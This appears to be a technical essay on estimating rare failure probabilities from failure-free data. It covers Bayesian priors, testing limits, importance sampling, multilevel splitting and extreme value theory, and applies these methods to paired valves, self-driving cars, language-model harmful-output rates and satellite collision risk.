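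| Prior | Mean after 10 patients | Mean after 167 patients | Upper bound after 167 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 8.3% | 0.59% | 1.8% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 4.5% | 0.30% | 1.1% |
| Informative, Beta(0.042, 27.96) | 0.11% | 0.022% | 0.11% |

The informative prior combines the old agent's rate with a judgement that the new agent's rate is 95 per cent likely to be less than five times that. Winkler and colleagues prefer this kind of prior because the other two put half their probability on rates above 50 per cent, and nobody expects a contrast agent to harm most patients.

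After 10 patients, the largest mean is 75 times the smallest. More failure-free data would lower all three means, but the largest would stay at least 23 times the smallest, because with no failures the mean stays proportional to a. Only actual failures could bring the ratio below 23.

The same thing happens with the valves. An engineer who trusts the aid might start from a Beta(0.5, 222,222) prior, which has a mean of 2.25 × 10⁻⁶. After 1,000 failure-free demands the mean is 2.24 × 10⁻⁶, so the test has barely changed the estimate. A colleague who starts from the Jeffreys prior gets a mean of 5 × 10⁻⁴ from the same test. Anyone who reports a Bayesian estimate from failure-free data should therefore report the prior too.

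Using an upper bound instead of a mean isn't always cautious. A higher false-positive rate, for example, makes a disorder look less likely after a positive test. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at about 2 per cent, while using the mean from an informative prior put it at about 5 per cent.

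*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining upper bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose that two valves have each had 2,000 demands without a failure, so that each has a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.0015. If the valves fail independently and the analyst starts from uniform priors, the chance that the true probability of both failing exceeds the product of the bounds is about 0.8 per cent, not 5 per cent.

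### Why testing can't confirm the smallest probabilities

Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument that testing cannot confirm very high reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, failures would be 10 billion hours apart on average, so a tester would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

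They allowed one exception, for systems that face few demands in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The valves also face few demands, but nobody can test them that fast.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analysed failure data from a command and control system whose developers corrected faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A fix may also introduce a new fault, and only more testing can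 rule that out.

Littlewood and Strigini then asked what an observer can conclude from a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. An observer must already have seen a billion hours without a failure before there is an even chance of a billion more.

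An observer who starts with an opinion about the system can reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of that opinion. In one example, the observer wants to conclude, after a test of only 1,000 hours, that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the chance was already 46 per cent before the test, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

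A developer's track record is usually too short to justify a strong prior. If ten earlier projects all met their reliability targets, an observer with no other information should still give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. Littlewood and Strigini expected only a modest gain from combining such a record with test results. They suggested designing systems that don't need such reliable software. Draft British nuclear guidance of the time took that approach and barred analysts from assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. An aid's estimate of two in a million for a software-controlled valve would have been well below that limit.

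Engineers often get around the limits of testing by multiplying probabilities, as the aid did. Butler and Finelli examined this step for a system in which three versions of a program vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each version fails on one run in a million, independently of the others, the system's failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run per second. Without assuming independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 per cent.

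Ordinary testing can't settle whether the versions fail independently. Suppose that each version fails about once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often than if their failures were independent. A century of testing would probably include no joint failure. Programs have turned out not to be independent where joint failures are common enough to observe. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than they would expect from independent failures. Programs can share design errors, much as valves can share a relay or a power supply.

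A very low target can make sense even if nobody can confirm it in advance. Littlewood and Strigini note that a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Evidence that a system meets such a target may come only from using many copies of it.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. By the rule of three, showing that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers at the time, would take about 275 million miles without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12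 and a half years to cover that distance.

Measuring the rate is harder than bounding it. An estimate within 20 per cent of the truth, at 95 per cent confidence, requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the target rate. The same 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, includes the reply that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. But a fleet of that size would expose the public to the risk it was measuring. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

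### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to shorten such tests without requiring a complete prior. Engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most some small value ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the analyst uses the one least favourable to the conclusion.

Suppose that the conclusion is that p is no higher than a larger value b, and that the engineer's prior confidence in ε is θ. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, and the remaining 1 − θ just above b. After n demands without a failure:

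P(p ≤ b) ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If a car company is 90 per cent confident before road testing that its cars' death rate is at most a tenth of the target, it needs about 76 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the target. Under the rule of three, it would need 275 million. The lower figure depends on the company's initial 90 per cent confidence, which has to come from other evidence, such as simulations and analysis of the design. Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about strong priors apply to that evidence too.

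The same approach can put an upper limit on the mean for the valves. Suppose the engineer is 90 per cent confident that the joint failure probability is no higher than the aid's figure, and knows that the probability can't exceed 0.0015. Before any joint test, the mean could be as high as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. After 1,000 failure-free demands, it is at most 4 × 10⁻⁵. That limit is still about 18 times the aid's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 per cent chance that the aid's figure is too low.

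*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models. The method starts with a set of priors instead of one, updates each with the test results, and reports the range of answers. A wide range shows that the data have not settled the question.

### Importance sampling

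Physical tests are slow because nearly every demand succeeds. Direct computer simulation has the same problem, though each run is cheaper. The relative standard error of a direct estimate is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of runs and p is the failure probability, so estimating a probability of 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes about 44 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making failures more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. Let f(x) be the probability of a particular run x under the original conditions, and g(x) its probability under the altered ones. Let h(x) be 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. After k altered runs, the estimate is:

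p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

The run's weight is the ratio f/g, so a run that the altered simulation produces a thousand times too often counts as a thousandth of a run. The estimate equals the true probability on average, as long as the altered simulation can produce every kind of failure that the original can.

For the valves, an analyst could raise each valve's failure probability from 0.0015 to 0.5:

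1. Both valves now fail in about a quarter of the runs, so 1,000 runs contain about 250 joint failures.
2. Each joint failure has a weight of (0.0015/0.5)² = 9 × 10⁻⁶.
3. The estimate is 250 × 9 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 2.25 × 10⁻⁶.

The standard error is about 5.5 per cent of the estimate. Direct simulation would need about 150 million runs to do as well.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide the error into two parts:

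(relative standard error)² = (1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of altered runs that end in failure, and D measures how much the weights vary among those failures. In the valve example, r is 0.25 and D is zero, because every joint failure has the same weight. Making failures more common reduces the first part, but it can increase the second if the altered simulation over-represents some kinds of failure and under-represents others.

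That kind of neglect is hard to notice. Suppose the simulation also includes a shared relay that fails once in 10,000 demands and disables both valves, so the true probability of system failure is about 10⁻⁴. If the analyst raises the valves' failure probabilities but not the relay's, about nine in ten tests of 1,000 runs will contain no relay failure and will give an estimate near two in a million, with a small apparent error. Yang and colleagues warn that the same problem can occur in language models, where weights can look stable simply because the sample contains none of the neglected failures.

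The method also assumes the simulation is correct. If the simulation leaves out the relay, even a billion runs will not reveal it.

### Rare outputs of language models

Language models suit these methods because researchers can run them repeatedly and, with open models, calculate the probability of each response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often five open models respond harmfully to a given request. A single test can miss most of this risk. When the researchers took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response to each of 313 requests, 1.6 per cent of the responses were harmful. When they drew 10,000 responses to each request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74 per cent of the requests.

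To avoid drawing so many samples, they sampled from an altered copy of each model that produced harmful responses more often, then weighted each response by its probability under the original model. They could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful responses about 95 per cent of the time.

The researchers checked estimates from 1,000 weighted samples against 10,000 direct samples per request, and the two generally agreed. The check is weaker for the rarest responses. If the direct samples contain ten harmful responses, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true probability is 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. With only one, the interval is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so an importance-sampling estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and still appear to agree. The researchers left out requests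 for which the direct samples contained no harmful response. They also used other language models to judge which responses were harmful, and errors in those judgements affect both sets of samples.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could calculate in another way. In most of their tests, the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in the response. For each response, they could add up the probabilities that the model computed for this token at each step until it appeared. Averaging these sums over many responses gives a precise reference value, even if the token never appears.

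The researchers tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a 10 per cent error would take about 10¹¹ responses by direct sampling. On GPT-2, their method used 128 samples per estimate after they had trained an altered model for the event. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, about one estimate in 20 was off by more than a factor of 16. Estimates this imprecise are far from adequate for many purposes, but they can distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. For the rarest single-token events, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even when training is counted.

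These tests show that importance sampling can work at very low probabilities. They are weaker evidence that it works for failures such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files, because nobody has an independent reference value to check those estimates against.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting leaves the original probabilities alone and approaches the rare event through a series of more common ones. If F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, then the probability of the last one is:

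P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

Suppose an analyst has a simulation of how long a valve takes to open and wants the probability that the valve takes more than a minute.

1. The analyst simulates 1,000 demands and keeps the slowest 100. The fastest of these sets the first threshold, say 12 seconds.
2. The analyst makes small random changes to the conditions in those 100 runs, such as temperature and friction, to produce 1,000 runs that all exceed 12 seconds. If a change brings a run below the threshold, the analyst keeps the previous version instead. The changes must also follow the original probabilities, so that likely conditions stay more common than unlikely ones.
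3. The slowest 100 of the new runs set the next threshold, and the process repeats.
4. After five thresholds, suppose that 225 of the latest 1,000 runs exceed a minute. The estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.225 = 2.25 × 10⁻⁶.

This takes about 6,000 runs, although many of them resemble one another and so carry less information than independent runs would. The method needs a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as opening time. A record of only whether the valve opened is not enough. Splitting can also miss sudden failures. A broken relay stops a valve that was opening quickly a moment before, so keeping only the slowest runs would not help the analyst find that failure.

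In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate how often prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive responses. Response length shows how close a prompt came to producing such a response. The method needs only the model's responses, so the researchers could test the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open ones. Some estimates took as few as 200 responses.

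Splitting can also happen while a model is still writing. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause generation at intervals and group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. They copy some responses in the promising groups and drop some in the others. Each response has a weight that is divided equally among its copies, so if a response with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each gets 0.001. The estimated probability is the total weight of the responses that end in the rare event.

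Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average however they group the responses, because the total weight of each group stays the same. A poor grouping only makes the estimate less precise. They estimate that direct sampling needs around a million responses for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵.

### Extrapolating from the largest values

Importance sampling and splitting both produce examples of the rare event. Extreme value theory estimates its probability from less extreme cases. For many kinds of data, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a known family of curves:

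P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets how slowly the tail decays. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). An analyst chooses a threshold, fits σ and ξ to the values above it, and extends the curve to the level of interest.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 recorded opening times exceed 20 seconds, and that the fitted curve has σ = 2 seconds and ξ = 0. The probability of an opening taking more than 40 seconds is then 0.01 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. If ξ is 0.1, it is about 9.8 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 22 times higher. A hundred values are too few to distinguish these two tail shapes, so the estimate can depend more on which shape is chosen than on the data.

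Angell and colleagues describe how Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory in 2025 to forecast the worst risk that a language model would face on new queries. Because sampling each query thoroughly was too expensive, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful response as a stand-in for the total. Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with their importance-sampling estimates. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is:

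P(worst risk > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1 per cent of queries exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries will exceed it is 63 per cent. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, and their predictions for the other 70 per cent were close. But this formula alone does not extrapolate. If no query in the evaluation set exceeds τ, the estimated risk is zero, and the analyst needs to fit the tail of the distribution to get a nonzero estimate.

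### Which inputs the estimate covers

Each of these estimates holds for a particular distribution of inputs. Software engineers call the distribution a system receives in use its operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues include it in their estimates by weighting each type of task by how often users request it. The same model may therefore have different failure probabilities for a programmer and a lawyer.

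Small changes in the wording of a request can change a language model's failure probability by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the rewordings more likely to produce a harmful response. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful response from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45. For another, Phi-4's rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be far off for a user who words the same request differently.

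Eshra and colleagues avoid making claims about real users. They draw their prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and their estimates varied substantially when they changed that distribution. They describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not ... estimates of deployment prevalence". Such figures can help a developer compare models on the same prompts, but a company can't use them to predict how many failures its customers will see.

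For the valves, the inputs are the conditions under which operators call on them. Suppose the pair fails on 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ of demands in a cool room and on one in a thousand in a hot one. If 1 per cent of demands come when the room is hot, the overall probability of failure is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. If 10 per cent do, it is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, or 45 times the aid's figure, although neither valve has changed. An engineer who has test results for both conditions can recalculate the overall probability for any mix of the two. Tests done only in a cool room put no useful limit on the probability of failure in a hot one.

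## Carry the uncertainty in the inputs through the calculation

The aid multiplied 0.0015 by 0.0015 as if both figures were exact. But 0.0015 is the mean of a range of values that fit the valves' records, and PRA analysts carry the whole range through the fault tree. Doing so for the valves raises the failure probability from 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.0 × 10⁻⁶.

### From a single figure to a range

Analysts often describe an uncertain failure probability with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. This distribution suits small probabilities because it excludes negative values and expresses uncertainty as a factor, such as "five times higher or lower". Analysts usually measure its width by the error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. With an error factor of 5, the analyst is 90 per cent sure that the true value lies between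 a fifth of the median and five times it.

A lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.0015 and an error factor of about 5 closely matches the figures that Drouin and colleagues use for the valves. Its median is about 0.0009, and its 5th and 95th percentiles are about 0.0002 and 0.005. An analyst can get such a distribution by updating a prior with the valves' records or, if the records contain too little data, by asking experts.

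The calculation then has four steps:

1. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input from its distribution.
2. It puts these values through the fault tree and stores the result.
3. It repeats the first two steps thousands of times.
4. The analyst reports the mean of the results, with their 5th and 95th percentiles.

This is Monte Carlo sampling. The standard error of the mean is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the results and n is the number of repetitions. For the valves, s is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, more than six times the mean, so reducing the standard error to 10 per cent of the mean takes about 4,300 repetitions. Drouin and colleagues advise increasing n until the standard error is small enough or stops changing much. They prefer Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into intervals of equal probability and draws from every interval, because it needs far fewer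 repetitions.

### Two valves, one set of records

In the first step, the computer should draw one value, X, and use it for both valves, which makes the system's failure probability X². The valves are of the same type, and their failure probability comes from the same records, so if 0.0015 is too low for valve A, it is too low for valve B as well. PRA analysts call this link between the inputs the state-of-knowledge correlation.

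Suppose both valves came from the same batch, which is equally likely to be good, with a failure probability of 0.0005 per valve, or bad, with 0.0025. The mean for one valve is still 0.0015. But the probability that both fail is either 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ or 6.25 × 10⁻⁶, and the mean of those is 3.25 × 10⁻⁶, not the 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ that comes from squaring 0.0015. The result is higher because, after squaring, the bad batch raises the mean by more than the good batch lowers it.

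For any distribution, the mean of the square is the square of the mean plus the variance:

E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X)

6.0 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ + 3.75 × 10⁻⁶

More than half of the corrected estimate therefore comes from not knowing the valves' failure probability. The variance of the system's failure probability grows even more, by a factor of about 50:

Same data: E(X⁴) − E(X²)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁹

Separate data: E(X²)² − E(X)⁴ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹

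The means in the table come from Drouin and colleagues' figures, and the percentiles assume a lognormal distribution.

| Probability that both valves fail | Separate data | Same data |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Median | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mean | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 95th percentile | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The correction doesn't mean that one valve's failure makes the other more likely to fail. That would be a common-cause failure, which needs to be modeled separately.

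The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the input is. For two components with lognormal distributions, it multiplies the mean by 1.6 if the error factor is 3, by 7 if it is 10, and by about 70 if it is 30. The correction also grows with the number of components. For three valves like these in parallel, the mean rises about 19-fold, from 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ to 6.4 × 10⁻⁸.

Correcting only the final result can be too late, because programs usually discard cut sets below some cut-off to keep a large model manageable. Suppose an emergency occurs once in ten years and damages the plant only if all three valves fail. The uncorrected frequency is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year, so a program with a cut-off of 10⁻⁹ per year would discard this cut set, although its corrected frequency is 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

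For a whole plant, the correction is often small. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) reports that it added less than 10 per cent to the core damage frequency in several sample models. Most of the important cut sets in a plant don't contain two components with the same data. With an error factor of 5, such pairs can account for up to about 8 per cent of the total before the correction exceeds 10 per cent. The correction can still be large for particular accidents. In the question about two valves rupturing together, the only cut set is such a pair, so the correction applies in full. An engineer should ask whether the aid drew one value for both components in each repetition or a separate value for each.

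### Why regulators use the mean

The corrected mean is about seven times the median because a few very high values pull it up. Under the lognormal assumption, the mean lies at the 84th percentile, so the analyst thinks there is a 16 per cent chance that the true probability is higher. Drouin and colleagues cite a 1997 NRC staff paper which found that the mean typically falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles in PRA results. The mean of a lognormal distribution falls in that range when the error factor is between about 6 and 16.

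American acceptance guidelines, the limits that the NRC compares PRA results with, use means partly for consistency with the NRC's safety goals, which also use means. Standard decision theory also uses the mean, or expected value. The mean also takes some account of the uncertainty, because if two systems have the same median, the one with the wider lognormal distribution has the higher mean.

The mean can still surprise a reader who expects the most likely value. The aid's original answer of 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ lies at about the 69th percentile of the corrected distribution. The analyst therefore thinks the true probability is probably lower than that answer, even though the mean is 2.7 times higher than it. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that no single figure captures everything in a distribution, which is a good reason to report the percentiles too.

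### Showing the range

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), also known as NUREG-1150, displayed the core damage frequencies of five American nuclear plants as vertical bars on a logarithmic scale. Each bar ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, with marks for the mean and the median, and covered one to two orders of magnitude. The same format, turned on its side, works for the valves:

```
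                10⁻⁸      10⁻⁷      10⁻⁶      10⁻⁵      10⁻⁴
                |---------|---------|---------|---------|
Separate data            [=========o====x====]
Same data            [=============o========x====]

                o = median     x = mean
```

Bars like these discourage readers from ranking plants by their means alone. The bars for Surry and Sequoyah overlapped so much that the difference between the two plants meant little, but readers could be fairly confident that a third plant, Grand Gulf, had a lower frequency than either. The bars also help readers compare a plant with a limit, because they show how much of the distribution lies below the limit. Grand Gulf's median was about one in a million per year, but its 95th percentile was above one in 100,000, and the NRC considered it incomplete to report only the median.

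A note under the chart advised caution with any frequency below one in 100,000 per year, because the analysis might have left events out. The bars show the uncertainty that the analysts put into the model. They exclude core damage caused by fires and earthquakes, which the NRC plotted separately for two of the plants.

### Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

A neural network has no table of component failure rates, but developers can apply the same idea to its weights, the numbers that it learns in training. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Calculating that distribution exactly is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it. A deep ensemble is a simpler alternative. Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and treat them as samples. With T samples, each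 giving a probability pₜ, the estimate and its uncertainty are:

p̄ = (1/T) Σ pₜ

u² = (1/T) Σ (pₜ − p̄)²

When probabilities are very small, one network in an ensemble can determine the average. If five networks estimate a valve's failure probability as 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the average is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of it comes from the last network. The shared-data correction applies here too, so to estimate how often two identical valves both fail, the aid should square each network's estimate before averaging.

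The spread of an ensemble shows only where its members disagree. If the training data contain no valves in hot rooms, every member has to guess how heat affects them, and networks with the same design may make the same wrong guess. Suppose that each member's error has a variance of σ² and that the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. For M members:

Variance of the average's error = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

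Expected variance between members = σ² (1 − ρ)

With five members and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average's error is 0.84σ² and the expected variance among the members is 0.2σ², so the average's typical error is about twice what the spread suggests. Adding more members barely helps, because the variance of the average's error can't fall below 0.8σ². Asking one language model the same question five times is even worse, because all five answers come from the same weights.

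Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested an ensemble and five other methods on artificial data with two equally common classes, so they knew the true probability at every point. All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where training data were plentiful. In the outer regions, where data were sparse, they were calibrated only if the true probabilities happened to match their extrapolations. Average scores hid this because few test points lay in those regions.

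The researchers also tested the methods on points far outside the training data. Most of the data lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre, and the furthest test points were 700 to 1,000 units away. All four neural-network methods reported almost no uncertainty at those furthest points. The two non-neural methods reported more uncertainty, but this could worsen their calibration in the outer regions, where the true probability was sometimes extreme.

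These results concern unusual inputs, not small probabilities, and the study didn't include a full Bayesian neural network. They still give an engineer reason to distrust a narrow spread for an unfamiliar valve. Methods that move towards 50 per cent when they lack data don't solve the problem either, because 50 per cent is a poor default for a valve that normally fails about once in 700 demands.

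### Does a probability of a probability mean anything?

A failure probability already expresses uncertainty, so putting a distribution on it can seem redundant. Pearl (2013) explains this difficulty in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* When operators try to use the valves, the system either fails or works, and neither outcome shows whether the failure probability was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵.

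The distribution also makes no difference to a single bet. Pearl imagines a coin from a dishonest gambler. It has an 80 per cent chance of being fair, a 10 per cent chance of being biased to land heads 60 per cent of the time and a 10 per cent chance of being biased to land heads 40 per cent of the time. Anyone betting on the next toss should treat it like a fair coin. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) gives the general rule that the probability of an event must equal the mean of the distribution over its possible probabilities. By this rule, an engineer who cares about one demand on the valves needs only the figure of 6.0 × 10⁻⁶.

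However, the analyst needed the distribution to calculate that figure. The distribution also matters when there are many demands. Over 100,000 demands, a system with a known failure probability of 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once. With the lognormal distribution for the pair, that chance is about 20 per cent. The expected number of failures is 0.6 in both cases, but failures are more likely to cluster in the second, because one bad batch would cause many of them.

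Pearl keeps the spread but interprets it as how far the probability would move if we learned certain facts, such as the valves' batch. Before checking the batch, the engineer in the earlier example puts the pair's failure probability at 3.25 × 10⁻⁶. Checking either lowers that figure by a factor of 13 or roughly doubles it. A second engineer who had the same estimate but no doubt about the batch would learn nothing from checking. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) takes a similar view and derives these higher-order probabilities entirely from the original model.

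The width of the range then depends on which facts the analyst includes. Pearl credits the statistician Bruno de Finetti with warning that a clever choice of facts can produce any width. If the analyst included the exact friction on every surface of the valve, for example, the probability would range from nearly zero to nearly one. An aid that reports a range should therefore list the facts that could move the probability within it.

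Others object that using a distribution implies more knowledge than the analyst has. *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis* (Guarro, 2014) discusses a case in which an analyst knows only that one failure probability is between 0.2 and 0.4 and another is between 0.3 and 0.5. Their product must be between 0.06 and 0.2, and some researchers think the analyst can say no more. If the analyst treats all values in each range as equally likely, the product's distribution has a peak in the middle that no evidence supports.

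If each valve's failure probability were given only as a range of 0.0002 to 0.005, the result for the pair would be a range of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, with no mean. That range doesn't overstate what is known, but it is hard to use, and Guarro doubts that a method combining such ranges with ordinary probabilities can handle the very large models common in PRA. Guarro also warns that component figures can mislead even when analysts combine them correctly. For space launch vehicles, failure probabilities predicted from component data have been too low by a factor of ten or more, so some analysts start from the record of whole vehicles instead.

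### When worse data make a collision look less likely

When a satellite is about to pass close to another object, analysts estimate the distance between them from tracking data and calculate the probability of a collision. This calculated probability can fall as the tracking data get worse, an effect known as probability dilution. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) explain why this happens in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*.

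Suppose that two objects collide if their centres come within 5 metres of each other, and that the best estimate is a miss by 25 metres. If the error is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation in both directions, the calculation gives:

| Standard deviation of the error | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.0013% |
| 17.5 m | 1.5% |
| 50 m | 0.44% |
| 500 m | 0.005% |

At first, more error makes a collision more plausible. Beyond a certain point, it spreads the probability over so much space that little of it remains in the small region where the objects collide. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the formula is:

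P(collision) = 1 − e^(−R²/2S²)

Here R is the collision distance and S is the standard deviation. When S is ten times R, the result is 0.5 per cent, so an operator will be at least 99.5 per cent confident that the satellites are safe, whatever the tracking data show.

Balch and colleagues call this false confidence. The result would make sense if the satellites were moving at random, but the uncertainty comes from poor tracking, which doesn't affect their paths. A low alarm threshold stops helping once S is large enough relative to R. Balch and colleagues examined a threshold of 0.044 per cent, which a NASA group used to identify high-risk encounters. An alarm at that threshold detects about 91 per cent of impending collisions when S is ten times R, but none when S is more than 34 times R. For the objects in the table, that happens once the standard deviation exceeds about 170 metres.

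Their false confidence theorem generalises the point. For almost any continuous distribution that analysts use to describe an unknown quantity, some false statement will receive at least 99 per cent belief in at least 99 per cent of data sets. The same holds for any other belief level and frequency below 100 per cent. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that, in at least 99 per cent of data sets, it receives no more than 1 per cent of the probability. The statement that the true value lies outside this region is false, but in those data sets it receives at least 99 per cent of the probability.

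Many of these statements are of no practical interest, such as the claim that a distance isn't within a millimetre of its true value. But *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) argues that the problem also affects statements that look innocuous. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found that the more extreme cases involve non-linear functions of several unknowns. The distance between two satellites and the product of two failure probabilities are both such functions. For the valves, though, a wider distribution with the same mean raises the estimate, so uncertainty makes that estimate more cautious.

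*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) compares the usual Bayesian calculation of the probability that two satellites will collide with a method designed to give correct error rates in repeated use. In its example, the satellites collide if they pass within a distance of 2.00, and the true distance is 1.99. When the observed distance was 5.00 with a standard deviation of 2.50, the Bayesian probability of a collision was just under 5 per cent, while the other method gave 22 per cent confidence in a collision. Over many simulated data sets, that method wrongly gave more than 95 per cent confidence in a miss only 5 per cent of the time. The Bayesian probability of a miss rose as the noise increased.

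A Bayesian can reply that these tests consider only satellites that are going to collide, and an operator doesn't know which ones those are. The calculation starts from a flat prior, which treats all positions as equally likely, and in most of them the satellites are far apart. If real encounters follow that pattern, then out of 1,000 with a best estimate of a direct hit and S ten times R, about five will end in a collision, as the calculation predicts. The critics are also right that the operator will have been 99.5 per cent confident of safety in all five. The Bayesian is counting errors among all encounters with similar data, while the critics are counting them among actual collisions.

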